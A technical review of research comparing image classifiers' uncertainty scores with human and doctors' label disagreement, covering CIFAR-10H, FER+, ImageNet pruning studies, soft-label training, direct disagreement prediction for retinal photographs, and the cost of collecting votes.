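Differences between images in how much people disagree could by themselves have a large effect on the correlation. Suppose a network's uncertainty rises in proportion to human disagreement, with random error added, and the correlation is 0.30. If human disagreement varied twice as much between images and nothing else changed, the correlation would rise to 0.53. That increase is about as large as the gap between the correlations on CIFAR-10H and FER+. Average vote entropy is more than three times as high on FER+ as on CIFAR-10H, and Singh and Pakrashi describe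 the FER+ values as much more spread out. A classifier could therefore get a better correlation on faces without being any better at detecting ambiguity.

The two MobileNets also performed differently on the two datasets, correctly classifying 93% and 95% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs but only about 78% of the FER+ faces. When many training faces are ambiguous, a network that can't memorise all their labels must spread its probability over several expressions. On CIFAR-10, almost every label is predictable from the picture, so ten passes of training are enough to make a network nearly certain about most photographs. Its remaining uncertainty is tiny for both clear and mildly ambiguous photographs, which makes it hard to rank them by uncertainty.

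### Newer models

Singh and Pakrashi's September 2026 paper tested architectures published between 2016 and 2019. The other two comparisons also used ResNets or closely related architectures. These designs are still common and make studies easier to compare, but the results may not carry over to the large models that now process both images and text.

The closest tests of such models use different tasks. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) tested thirteen models on visual entailment, in which a model judges whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The median rank correlation between a model's predictive entropy and human uncertainty was 0.147, lower than most of the results for image classifiers. It was 0.235 on a text-only version of the task. For pictures, 54% of the correlations were statistically significant, compared with 88% for text. Eleven of the thirteen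 models had higher entropy on the picture task, but this did not bring their uncertainty closer to that of people.

The low correlations in *In the Eye of the Beholder* are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10H. The paper measured entropy rather than disagreement between several versions of a model, and people can disagree about the wording of a statement as well as about the picture. Still, the correlations give no reason to think that newer models have solved the problem.

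An uncertainty score can also rise on the images people find ambiguous while the predicted probabilities remain far from people's votes. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (2025) divided questions about pictures into three groups by how much people's answers varied, and found that large vision-language models have particular difficulty predicting the range of human answers in the group with the most variation.

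Mucsányi and colleagues found something similar in ordinary classifiers. The distance between each method's central prediction and the human votes grew with vote entropy, with a rank correlation between 0.45 and 0.52 on ImageNet and above 0.59 on CIFAR-10H. Overconfidence would produce this pattern. For example, a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01 is only 0.01 bits from a unanimous vote for "cat", but 1.7 bits from a vote of 60 to 40.

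## Which images divide the models but not people, and which divide people but not the models?

Classifiers learn from one collection of labelled images, so they can disagree about an unusual picture of an object that people easily recognise. People have seen far more of the world, but they usually don't know the rules that a dataset's makers followed when labelling it. They can therefore disagree about a picture whose label follows an unfamiliar rule, even when the networks agree. In Singh and Pakrashi's counts, images that divided only the networks made up 2.6% of the CIFAR-10H photographs and 5.2% of the FER+ faces, and images that divided only people were far more common.

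### Images that divide only the models

Anyone who knows magpies can recognise one from an odd angle or in extreme close-up. If the training set contains few such pictures, separately trained networks may assign the same picture to different classes, as the p(1 − p)/n formula suggests. The same can happen with a familiar object against an unexpected background, or with a painting or sculpture of an animal that the training set shows mostly in photographs.

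Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, tested whether ImageNet photographs are harder for networks when they show objects in odd ways. Eight people judged how odd the presentation was in 300 photographs. The networks' average accuracy was 61% on normal photographs, 55% on slightly odd ones and 34% on very odd ones. But low accuracy doesn't always mean high variance, because the networks may all make the same mistake.

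Pictures from unfamiliar classes, such as the letters that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed to networks trained on digits, divide the models but not people, provided that people may answer "none of these". If people had to choose a digit for the letter K, their votes would probably split too. Whether a picture counts as ambiguous to people can therefore depend on the answers they are allowed to give.

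### Pruned and unpruned networks

The most detailed human study of images that divide networks comes from research on pruning, which sets many of a network's weights to zero to save memory and computation. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 for each level of pruning, then looked for images where the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. When they removed 90% of the weights, the answers differed on 10.3% of the ImageNet test images and 2.2% of the CIFAR-10 ones. The unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of these ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set.

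To find out what was unusual about these images, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to examine 1,230 ImageNet images, a balanced mix of images on which the two groups of networks differed and images on which they agreed. The volunteers didn't know which were which. They answered six yes-or-no questions about each image:

- Does the recorded label accurately describe an object in the image?
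- Does the image show a single object?
- Are three given labels very close in meaning?
- Is the object a typical example of its class?
- Is the image corrupted, for example by blur, noise or overlaid text?
- Is the object an abstract representation, such as a painting?

| Volunteers' judgment | Networks agreed | Networks differed |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 8.9% | 20.1% |
| Several objects | 39.5% | 59.2% |
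| Very similar classes | 8.9% | 43.6% |
| Abstract depiction | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Corrupted image | 14.4% | 13.7% |

Hooker and colleagues count abstract depictions and images that require a choice between very similar classes as "atypical or challenging". Of the two, only abstract depictions seem likely to divide networks without dividing people, and they were rare. If each group had 615 images, about 21 in one and 35 in the other were abstract depictions, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gaps between the groups involve images with several objects or similar classes, which can easily divide people too. Many of the images are therefore probably ambiguous to both people and networks. The study can't confirm this, because the volunteers described the images instead of voting on their class.

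The gap for similar classes may also be partly due to how the question was presented. In the paper's CIFAR-10 examples, the three labels under each image are the recorded label and the most common predictions of the unpruned and pruned networks. If volunteers saw the same three labels, the two network labels always matched on images where the networks agreed, and often all three matched. Volunteers may not have thought of an image with three identical labels as a choice between similar classes.

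The result for corruption is surprising. Hooker and colleagues' summary lists lower image quality among the traits of these images, yet the shares of corrupted images were almost equal. In a separate test, they added artificial corruption to ImageNet pictures, and pruned networks lost more accuracy than unpruned ones. With shot noise, a grainy speckle, the unpruned networks were right 43.8% of the time and the heavily pruned ones 30.8%. Mild corruption of this sort could divide models while people still recognise the object. Heavy corruption makes people disagree too, but the models in an ensemble can still agree, as Wimmer and colleagues found when they reduced photographs to a few pixels.

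This study compares two populations of networks and doesn't measure the variance within one ensemble. If all 30 unpruned networks label an image "cat" and all 30 pruned ones label it "dog", the image meets the criterion, even though the networks within each group agree. An image that 16 networks in each group label "cat" and 14 label "dog" doesn't meet it, despite the nearly even split within each group.

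Some images also meet the criterion by chance. If every network, pruned or not, had a 60% chance of answering "cat" and otherwise answered "dog", the most common answers of two groups of 30 networks would still differ about 23% of the time. This may explain why 1,819 ImageNet images met the criterion even when Hooker and colleagues removed only 30% of the weights, which lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The networks in a standard ensemble would also be likely to disagree on the images that meet the criterion by chance.

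Pruning itself also affects which images a network can memorise. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, gave some CIFAR-10 training images random labels. An unpruned network fitted the false labels almost as well as the true ones, while a heavily pruned network fitted them much worse. Unpruned networks can memorise unusual or wrongly labelled images that pruned networks lack the capacity to memorise, so the two could answer differently on similar test images.

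### Images that are hard to learn

In *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*, Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020) use a related method that ranks images by how much their gradients vary during the training of a single network. They save the network at several points in training. For each saved version, they compute a gradient for each pixel, which measures how much a small change in that pixel would alter the pre-softmax score of the image's class. They then measure how much each pixel's gradient varies across the saved versions and average the result over all pixels. Finally, they adjust this average for the mean and spread of the same measure within the image's class, so that an image ranks high only if its gradients vary more than is usual for that class.

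Images with low scores tended to show a centred object on a plain, often white background. High-scoring images had more clutter, extreme close-ups, views from the side or above, partly hidden objects and heavy blur. The networks also made the most mistakes on high-scoring test images, but only when the scores came from late in training. When the scores came from early in training, high-scoring images had the lowest error rates.

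The listed traits fit images that are odd for a network but clear to a person, though blur and hidden objects can trouble people too. The score also picks up label errors. When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, those images had an average score of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the rest. But the two groups overlapped so much that, if the scores followed bell curves, a shuffled image would outrank an untouched one only about 60% of the time. The score was weak at detecting unfamiliar classes in ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. The highest-scoring quarter of the images contained 30% of these pictures and the lowest-scoring quarter contained 24%, whereas a useless score would put 25% in each.

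Agarwal and colleagues did not compare their scores with human votes, and no later test seems to have done so. The closest is *L-WISE* (2024), which used other measures of difficulty to predict how often people misclassified ImageNet animals when choosing among 16 classes. One was how early in training a network first got an image right, and another was how few layers it needed to reach its final answer. Both predicted errors less well than the score given to the correct class by a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Using that score requires knowing the correct class. *L-WISE* also predicted people's errors, not how much they disagreed.

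### Images that divide only people

Networks trained on the same labels tend to get many of the same images right and wrong. Meding and colleagues compared eleven very different networks on ImageNet, including some with unusual architectures and training methods. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least ten were wrong on another 11.5%. When they varied the architecture, random initialization or training procedure of a smaller network, the overlap in errors was about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. Adding more networks to an ensemble may therefore do little to reveal a mistake or bias that they all share.

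One such assumption concerns pictures of several objects. ImageNet's makers collected pictures by entering the name of a class into search engines, then asked people whether each picture contained an object of that class. Those people didn't know what the other classes were, so a picture could get the label "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) even if most of it showed a military uniform, which is another ImageNet class.

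Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, measured how often such labels differ from people's own choices. They took 10,000 validation images, ten per class, and collected about 14 possible labels for each image from ten classifiers and the original dataset. One group of annotators judged whether each label fitted the image, which usually left fewer than five labels per image. Another group then chose a label for every distinct object and identified the main object.

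Tsipras and colleagues found objects from more than one class in 2,156 of the images. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label. Classifiers still predicted ImageNet's label on these 650 much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the classifiers use regularities in the dataset. For example, pictures that show both a military uniform and a pickelhaube, a spiked helmet, are usually labelled "pickelhaube". If every member of an ensemble has learned this pattern, they will all predict "pickelhaube" with little variance, while people who don't know the pattern split between helmet and uniform.

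The share of images found to contain several objects depends on what people are asked. Tsipras and colleagues found several objects in 22% of their images, but the volunteers in Hooker and colleagues' study reported them in 40% even of the images on which the networks agreed. The volunteers were asked whether the image showed a single object, so they could also count things that have no ImageNet class.

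People also disagree about related classes, such as deer and horse in CIFAR-10H. Networks can learn to separate such classes if the dataset labels them consistently, even if the distinction is unclear to most people. ImageNet, for example, has 24 breeds of terrier. Tsipras and colleagues found that annotators confused closely related classes, especially dog breeds, more often than a standard classifier did.

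Some related classes divide both people and models. Tsipras and colleagues identified pairs of ImageNet classes that annotators often considered equally valid for the same picture. Classifiers separated some of these pairs well, probably because the search engines had returned mostly correct pictures for each class. On other pairs, even the best classifiers did no better than chance. On FER+, the networks' answers split largely between the same expressions as people's votes, such as sadness and a neutral face. Whether related classes divide the models seems to depend more on how consistently they are labeled than on how similar they are.

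### Telling the cases apart

The right response to a high-variance image depends on why the networks disagree. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) recommends collecting more images like it or giving it more weight in training if it is unusual, and relabelling or removing it if its label is wrong. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that researchers sometimes do the reverse, discarding rare but valid images as outliers and generating extra variants of corrupted ones.

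A few extra votes are the most direct check. If an image splits people 60 to 40, five voters will all choose the same class only about 9% of the time, so five matching votes are good evidence against strong disagreement. They are poor evidence against mild disagreement, since an image that splits people 90 to 10 gets five matching votes 59% of the time. Voters should see the whole list of classes and be able to mark several objects or "none of these", to distinguish unclear pictures from crowded or unfamiliar ones. If voters agree on a class other than the recorded one, the label is probably wrong or follows a convention they don't know.

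An engineer can use the network's internal representation of an image to find the nearest training images. If none are close, the image is probably unusual. If close neighbours have conflicting labels, the classes may overlap or some labels may be wrong. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a tool that displays such label conflicts, both between images with similar pixels and at each layer of the network, alongside the disagreement among human annotators.

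Distance alone poorly predicts which images people find hard. In *Was that so hard?*, Hannemose, Sundgaard and colleagues (2022) compared several scores with how hard medical students found it to diagnose skin lesions and how hard specialists found pictures of eardrums. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of images and usually gives smaller values than Spearman's.

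| Score | Skin lesions | Eardrums |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.118 | 0.216 |
| Distance from the centre of the image's own class | 0.137 | -0.140 |
| Closeness to its own class relative to the others | 0.239 | 0.354 |
| Labels of neighbouring images, adjusted by class | 0.247 | 0.440 |

The images that people found hard tended to lie near other classes as well as far from their own. All the scores except entropy need the correct diagnosis, so those scores are better for inspecting a labelled dataset than for screening new images.

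D'souza and colleagues found a way to separate unusual training images from wrongly labelled ones. They trained a network on flipped and cropped copies of the images and tracked the probability it gave to each recorded label. The probability rose for many unusual images but stayed low for those with wrong labels. Without the altered copies, the two groups were indistinguishable by the end of training. The separation was clearest when they altered only the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities. However, the wrong labels in their tests were random. Systematic errors, such as a whole set of sidewinders labelled as horned vipers, would be easier for a network to learn and so harder to catch this way.

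If engineers apply these checks only where the networks disagree, they will miss the images that divide only people. They can instead collect people's votes on a random sample of the images on which the networks agree. If people strongly dispute none of 300 such images, engineers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest are strongly disputed.

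## Can a model be trained to find disputed images better than variance does?

Networks trained on people's votes match those votes moderately better than ordinary classifiers do. In the one large medical test, a model trained to predict doctors' disagreement directly did slightly better than a classifier trained to predict their grades. Neither line of research compared its results with ensemble variance, so that comparison has to be indirect.

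### Training on soft labels

Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on the CIFAR-10H photographs, using the vote shares as soft labels, and trained the same designs on hard labels for comparison. They trained ten networks of each design and held out a different tenth of the photographs each time, so they could test every network on photographs whose votes it had not seen.

The soft-label networks were slightly more accurate on new pictures. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, which served here as test images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on shrunken ImageNet pictures of related animals, where a gazelle, for example, counted as a deer. The soft-label networks were also much less confident when wrong, and only a little less confident when right.

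In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues started with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further with several kinds of label. They scored each network by the soft-label penalty, which is lowest when the network's probabilities match the vote shares. The table shows the average penalty over four of the designs (a ResNet variant, VGG, DenseNet and PyramidNet).

| Labels in the further training | Penalty against human votes |
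|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.57 |
| Hard labels on blended pairs of images | 0.43 |
| Average votes for the whole class | 0.40 |
| Vote shares of each photograph | 0.32 |
| Hard labels drawn at random from each photograph's votes | 0.32 |

Because people disagree, the penalty can't fall below the average entropy of the votes, which is about 0.17 on this scale. The part above that minimum therefore fell from about 0.40 with hard labels to 0.15 with vote shares.

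Much of that improvement did not depend on identifying disputed photographs. About two thirds of it was achieved with labels that gave every photograph the average votes for its class. Under these labels, all cat photographs are treated the same, so a network can't learn from them which cats people find ambiguous. But a network that is too confident about everything can lower its penalty just by becoming less confident overall, without changing the order of the images.

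Drawing hard labels at random from the votes worked as well as using the vote shares. This makes sense because the average penalty over many random draws equals the penalty computed from the vote shares. Choosing the majority label every time loses information, but a dataset that kept one random vote per image would still show a network how often people disagree about images of a given type.

Mendes and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between the network's predictive entropy and the entropy of the votes, which is closer to a search for disputed images. They added some of the human votes to the training as soft labels and repeated their earlier comparison.

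| Images | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-16H | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-N | 0.003 | 0.09 |

By the same bell-curve estimate as before, picking the 10% of images with the highest entropy would find about 24% of the most disputed 10% on CIFAR-10H, up from 18%, and about 31% on ImageNet-16H, up from 24%. Mendes and colleagues consider the CIFAR-N correlation insignificant even after the increase, and conclude that adding human votes may not be enough to close the gap.

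These gains may also be overstated. Mendes and colleagues do not state clearly whether they tested the networks only on images whose votes were not used in training. If some images appeared in both the training and test sets, the networks may have partly memorised the votes. On ImageNet-16H, the hard-label network was trained on clean photographs and tested on noisy ones. If the soft-label network was trained on noisy photographs, part of its advantage could come from that exposure to noise.

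Soft labels improve the predicted probabilities, but they don't make variance a better score. If every ensemble member learned the vote shares perfectly, the variance would be zero on every image, disputed or not. Entropy is therefore a better way to rank images for models trained on soft labels.

### Predicting disagreement directly

A classifier has to learn which classes people choose before anyone can use its predictions to calculate how much those people disagree. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether a model could skip the first step. The paper, which is separate from their work on automation, compared two procedures for finding patients about whom doctors would disagree.

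The first method, uncertainty via classification, trains a classifier to predict the distribution of doctors' grades for each image. A formula then turns the predicted distribution into a disagreement score. The second method, direct uncertainty prediction, applies the same formula to the doctors' actual grades, then trains a model to predict the resulting score directly from the image.

One of their formulas gives the chance that two grades drawn at random from the distribution differ:

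disagreement = 1 − sum over grades of p(c)²

Here p(c) is the share of doctors who chose grade c. Another measure of disagreement is the variance of the grades, treated as numbers, which gives more weight to a dispute between grades 1 and 5 than to one between 1 and 2. This variance measures the spread within a single distribution of grades, so it isn't predictive variance.

The two procedures can give different answers because doctors often have information that the model lacks. They may have the patient's age, symptoms and medical history, while the model has only a photograph. Suppose two groups of patients, equal in number, have photographs that look the same. Using the medical histories, every doctor gives the first group grade 2 and the second group grade 3. The doctors never disagree about any of these patients, so the true score is always 0. A classifier does best by predicting each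 grade with a probability of one half, which gives a score of 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. A direct model is trained only on scores of 0, so it correctly predicts 0.

Raghu and colleagues prove this for any score that is concave, which means that mixing distributions never makes the score lower than the average of their separate scores. Both formulas above have this property, and so does entropy. With enough data, the direct model learns the average score of all patients whose photographs look the same. The classifier learns their average distribution, and the formula then scores that average. By Jensen's inequality, the second result is at least as high as the first, and it is strictly higher for these scores whenever the hidden information changes what the doctors would choose. For the disagreement score, the excess is

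score of the average − average score = sum over grades of the variance of p(c) among patients with the same photograph

In the example, each of the two grades has a variance of 0.25, so the excess is 0.5. The formula is again the law of total variance, with patients who share a photograph in place of ensemble members.

An excess that was the same for every image would not affect the ranking. The trouble comes when hidden information matters more for some images than for others. Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that produce numbers from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on −1 and the other on 1. Both classes are equally common. The doctors see the number itself, but the model sees only its absolute value. A doctor who sees the number o should give the second class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2o)), which leads to these scores:

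| Absolute value of the number | Probability of the likelier class, for a doctor | True disagreement | Score via classification | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

An input of 2 could come from either 2 or −2, so the two classes are equally likely given that input. The same is true of every other value, so the classifier's score is always 0.50. The direct model only has to predict how much doctors would disagree, which is the same for 2 and −2.

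Predictive variance would probably do even worse here. Since p would be 0.5 everywhere, the variance, p(1 − p)/n, would depend only on the amount of data, n. Numbers far from zero are rarer, so there is less data for them and the variance would be highest there, which is where the doctors agree most.

In less extreme simulations, with four or five bell curves in three to ten dimensions, Raghu and colleagues trained both kinds of model to find the points with the most disputed labels. The AUC was 0.56 to 0.69 for classification and 0.63 to 0.75 for direct prediction.

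They also tested a case in which nothing was hidden from the model. They blurred CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers by varying amounts and gave each picture three artificial labels, which were wrong more often when the blur was heavier. Direct prediction of which pictures had conflicting labels reached an AUC of 0.853 on CIFAR-10 and 0.880 on house numbers, while prediction via classification reached 0.791 and 0.758. The theorem doesn't explain this advantage, because it is about models that lack some of the information. A simpler explanation is that the direct model only had to learn how blurred a picture was, while the classifier also had to learn what it showed. People's disagreements have many causes besides blur, so this test probably makes the task look easier than it is.

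### Doctors' grades of retinal photographs

The main experiment used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Patients at grade 3 or above need to see a specialist soon. Most photographs had one to three grades, and the doctors disagreed on more than 20% of them about whether the patient needed a specialist.

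Raghu and colleagues first trained a large network to predict the distribution of grades. Training a network to predict disagreement directly requires photographs with at least two grades, and there were too few of these to train another large network. They therefore trained a much smaller network to predict disagreement from the first network's internal representation of each photograph. For a fair comparison, they also trained a small network of the same kind to predict the grade distribution, and adjusted its confidence using held-out data.

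Predicting the exact disagreement score worked poorly, so they divided the photographs into high and low disagreement at a score of 0.3. When a photograph has two or three grades, a single dissenting doctor is enough to put it above that threshold. The AUC for finding the high-disagreement photographs was as follows.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original grade classifier | 0.734 |
| Improved grade classifier | 0.766 |
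| Direct prediction, high or low disagreement | 0.781 |
| Direct prediction, exact scores as soft targets | 0.763 |

The first two models score disagreement via classification. Improving the classifier raised the AUC by 0.032, and switching to direct prediction added another 0.015. Direct prediction also did better when the target was the numerical variance of the grades (0.748 against 0.706) or their entropy (0.772 against 0.755). A direct model trained on one target still beat the classifiers on another, so the advantage doesn't depend on choosing the right measure of disagreement.

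The last row of the table makes the theorem a less convincing explanation. The theorem concerns a model that predicts the average disagreement score, which is what training on exact scores should produce. But the model trained on exact scores did no better than the improved classifier. Direct prediction did better only when the training target had the same high-or-low form as the test. Its advantage may come from being trained on the task it was tested on, rather than from avoiding the bias in the theorem.

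The small number of grades causes another bias. If a photograph has n grades, the score calculated from them is on average only (n − 1)/n of the true chance that two doctors disagree, which is half the true value with two grades and two thirds with three. The direct model learns from these scores, so it learns to predict less disagreement than a large group of doctors would show. If some types of photograph tend to get more grades than others, the bias could also change how the photographs rank.

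Raghu and colleagues then used a smaller set of photographs with much better labels. Each typically had more than ten individual grades, mostly from specialists, and a final grade that three doctors had agreed on after discussion. The models had to find photographs on which the majority grade differed from the agreed one. The best direct model had an AUC of 0.810 and the best classifier 0.790. In all five versions of the test, every direct model beat every classifier. The gap was smallest when the test counted only differences over whether the patient needed a specialist, with an AUC of 0.862 for the best direct model and 0.855 for the best classifier.

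This second test measures a different property of the photograph. A majority of doctors can agree on a grade that differs from the one reached after discussion, so the test partly measures doctors' errors. It matters for deciding when to ask for a second opinion.

Finally, they ranked the photographs by how far doctors' grades were, on average, from the agreed grade, and measured how well each model's scores reproduced the ranking. For comparison, they drew a few individual grades for each photograph and ranked the photographs by how far those grades were, on average, from the agreed grade.

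| Source of the ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 doctors | 0.585 |
| 4 doctors | 0.641 |
| Classifiers | 0.638 to 0.660 |
| 5 doctors | 0.676 |
| Direct models | 0.665 to 0.682 |
| 6 doctors | 0.728 |

On average, the classifiers' rankings were about as good as those from four doctors' grades, and the direct models' were about as good as those from five. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the doctors' grades were part of the data behind the target ranking, and scoring those grades required the agreed grade, which the models didn't have.

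All the scores via classification came from the output of one classifier trained on doctors' grades. Raghu and colleagues did not test the variance of an ensemble or of dropout runs. On FER+ and CIFAR-10H, disagreement between networks matched people's votes less closely than the networks' average entropy did. If the same is true of retinal photographs, direct prediction would beat ensemble variance by more than it beat the classifiers, but this would need testing.

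### Methods that need no votes

Collecting votes costs money, so several groups have looked for a better signal in ordinary hard labels. One approach, which Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori used in networks trained on faces, adds an output that estimates how noisy each class score is. If similar-looking images have conflicting labels, predicting more noise for them can lower the network's training penalty. With one label per image, however, this output still can't separate images that are ambiguous from images that the network has failed to learn to distinguish.

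An output can also be trained to predict the network's own mistakes. On CIFAR-10H, such an output did best in the comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, but DEUP, which also learns from a model's errors, did worst in the one by Mendes and colleagues.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, changed what the network learns about the images themselves. An ordinary classifier learns only which class is likely for a given image. A joint energy model also learns which images are likely in the first place, using the same network. It can do this because adding the same amount to every class score leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The overall level of the scores is therefore free to represent how typical an image is:

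probability of an image ∝ sum over classes of e^(class score)

To train this part, the program starts from an artificial image and changes it in 20 small, slightly random steps towards images to which the network assigns a higher probability. It then adjusts the network so that real photographs become more likely and these artificial images less likely. A mixing weight sets the balance between classifying images and learning which images are likely, from 0 for only the first to 1 for only the second.

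Chang Ortega and colleagues trained eleven networks of one design on CIFAR-10, using a weight from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, to set the mix between learning to classify and learning the images themselves. They scored each network against the CIFAR-10H votes with the same kind of penalty that Peterson and colleagues had used. The penalty was lowest at a weight of 0.8, although none of the networks had learned from human votes. Networks that learned only to classify usually found the most popular label but gave too little probability to the others. Networks that learned only the images spread their probability more widely but were worse at separating the classes.

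Without votes, though, nobody would have known to choose 0.8. In the other five comparisons with human vision that Chang Ortega and colleagues ran, the best weight was between about 0.3 and 0.6. Someone with a new collection of images would need some votes to find the best weight.

Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a high weight works well because people are unsure about unusual images. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. It also fits poorly with the finding that the Mahalanobis score, which measures how unusual an image is, had no correlation with human votes on ImageNet. A lower penalty could instead mean that the networks became less confident about all images, as in the class-average experiment. Chang Ortega and colleagues did not report how well the networks ranked photographs by disagreement.

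As a benchmark, they give the penalty between separate groups of people as 0.55. This can't be a lower limit on the scale Peterson and colleagues used, since their soft-label networks scored between 0.28 and 0.35 on the four designs above. The figure for people is probably higher because the penalty becomes very large when one group gives no votes to a class that someone in the other group chose, so the result depends on how researchers handle the zeros.

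*Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (Singh, Keane and Pakrashi, 2026) adds a second kind of disagreement to the usual one. In its example, ten models assess university applicants. All ten accept Alice, and would still accept her if her grades were slightly different. They split five to five on Mike. They all accept Mary, but would split if her grade average were 0.01 lower. A score based only on the models' answers for each applicant can't distinguish Mary from Alice.

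Their method, RAD, creates 99 slightly altered versions of each input by moving it part of the way towards similar training examples. For images, it makes these changes in a compressed representation and not pixel by pixel. It then runs 25 models on the original and the altered versions, which gives a table of 2,500 predicted classes. One score measures how far the models agree with each other across the table, and another measures how far each model's answers stay the same when the input changes. Both correct for agreement by chance:

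score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The second score could in principle help with the ambiguous images that variance misses. If all members of an ensemble have the same boundary between cat and dog, and an image lies on it, they may all classify it as a cat. The variance is then low, even though a tiny change to the image could make them all classify it as a dog.

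Singh and colleagues did not compare RAD's scores with human votes, so any correlation between the two is unknown. They define ambiguity relative to the models in use, and stress that the scores do not describe an absolute property of the data. On a collection of handwritten digits, RAD ranked 1, 2 and 7 as the most ambiguous. People may well confuse some of these digits too.

Their main test was abstention, in which a program withholds its answers on the most ambiguous inputs first, and the researchers average its accuracy on the remaining inputs as it withholds more. On MNIST, the only image collection that they processed through a compressed representation, the average accuracy was 0.910 for RAD, 0.965 for plain agreement between the 25 models, and 0.862 for withholding answers at random. Across 17 real datasets, RAD had the best average rank, but the difference from plain agreement was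 not statistically significant. All the models were decision trees, which classify inputs with a series of yes-or-no tests, so the results may not apply to neural networks. Two of the researchers, Singh and Pakrashi, compared neural networks with human votes the following month, but they used disagreement between networks without the altered inputs.

### What the votes cost

Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 judgments, or 0.75 cents each. The 51 votes on an average photograph cost about 38 cents, and the whole collection cost roughly $3,900 before fees. A network trained on these votes can score any number of new photographs for almost nothing.

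The alternative is to ask a few people about each new photograph. By the rough reliability estimate for CIFAR-10N, three people's votes on a photograph should correlate at about 0.44 to 0.57 with a score based on 51 other votes. The soft-label network in the study by Mendes and colleagues reached 0.34. The estimate comes from different photographs and less carefully screened workers, but it suggests that asking three people tells you more than the trained network does. At the price Peterson and colleagues paid, three votes cost a little over 2 cents, and the 51-vote training collection costs as much as three votes each on about 170,000 new photographs. For fewer photographs than that, asking people is probably both cheaper and more accurate.

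Training a model makes more sense for larger collections, or when there isn't time to collect votes. It also costs little when the votes already exist. Peterson and colleagues point out that many projects already collect several labels per image to settle on one. Keeping the individual labels adds nothing to the cost of labeling.

A project that does have to pay for votes may need far fewer than 51 per image. A model can be trained to predict the chance of two people disagreeing by asking just two people about each image and recording whether their answers differ. A single pair is weak evidence about its own image, but the average over similar images gives the right chance, without the bias that comes from calculating a score from a few votes. The 511,400 judgments in CIFAR-10H could have provided pairs for about 255,000 photographs. Those photographs would not have made a good test set,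 though, because testing a ranking requires many votes on each image.

Joint energy models require paying for computing instead of votes. Chang Ortega and colleagues allowed up to 36 hours on one graphics processor for each CIFAR-10 network, so trying all eleven weights could take almost 400 hours. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost about a tenth as much as CIFAR-10H. But the resulting network's ability to rank disputed images is untested.

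The case for training a model to find disputed images is much stronger in medicine, because doctors' time costs far more than online workers' time. A ranking as good as one from five doctors' grades per photograph would be expensive to obtain by hand. But an ordinary classifier trained on the same grades provides most of that value, since its ranking was already about as good as one from four doctors. Collecting more grades may not add much. When Raghu and colleagues trained on smaller samples of the photographs that had several grades, both methods performed about as well with 30% of those photographs as with all of them.

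## Does sending high-variance images to human reviewers help?

Sending high-variance images to human reviewers helps if the reviewers make fewer mistakes on them than the classifier would. Studies often find that classifiers have higher error rates on images with high uncertainty. Few measure how well people do on the same images, but based on the available numbers, people also seem to find them harder than average.

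### Choosing which images to defer

An engineer first computes an uncertainty score for each image in a labeled set that was not used in training. If a clinic's doctors have time to review 20% of images, the engineer sets the threshold at the score that 20% of those labeled images exceed. The program then sends each new image above the threshold to the doctors and accepts the classifier's answer on the rest. To find out whether this works, the engineer adds the mistakes among the accepted answers to the doctors' mistakes on the images they reviewed.

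Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, describe this approach and another that starts from a required accuracy. Both use an accuracy-coverage curve, which plots the classifier's accuracy on the images it keeps against the share it keeps, called its coverage. If the score is useful, accuracy rises as coverage falls, because the deferred images contain more than their share of the mistakes. The curve stays flat if the score is no better than deferring images at random. A clinic that needs 95% accuracy can look up the highest coverage at which the curve reaches 95%.

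The curve leaves out the deferred images. Calculating the whole system's accuracy also requires the reviewers' error rate on those images, and ignoring it amounts to assuming that reviewers are always right. That assumption is hard to test on many datasets. In the retinal photographs that Band and colleagues used, the correct label is a medical expert's grade, so there is no independent standard for judging a second expert.

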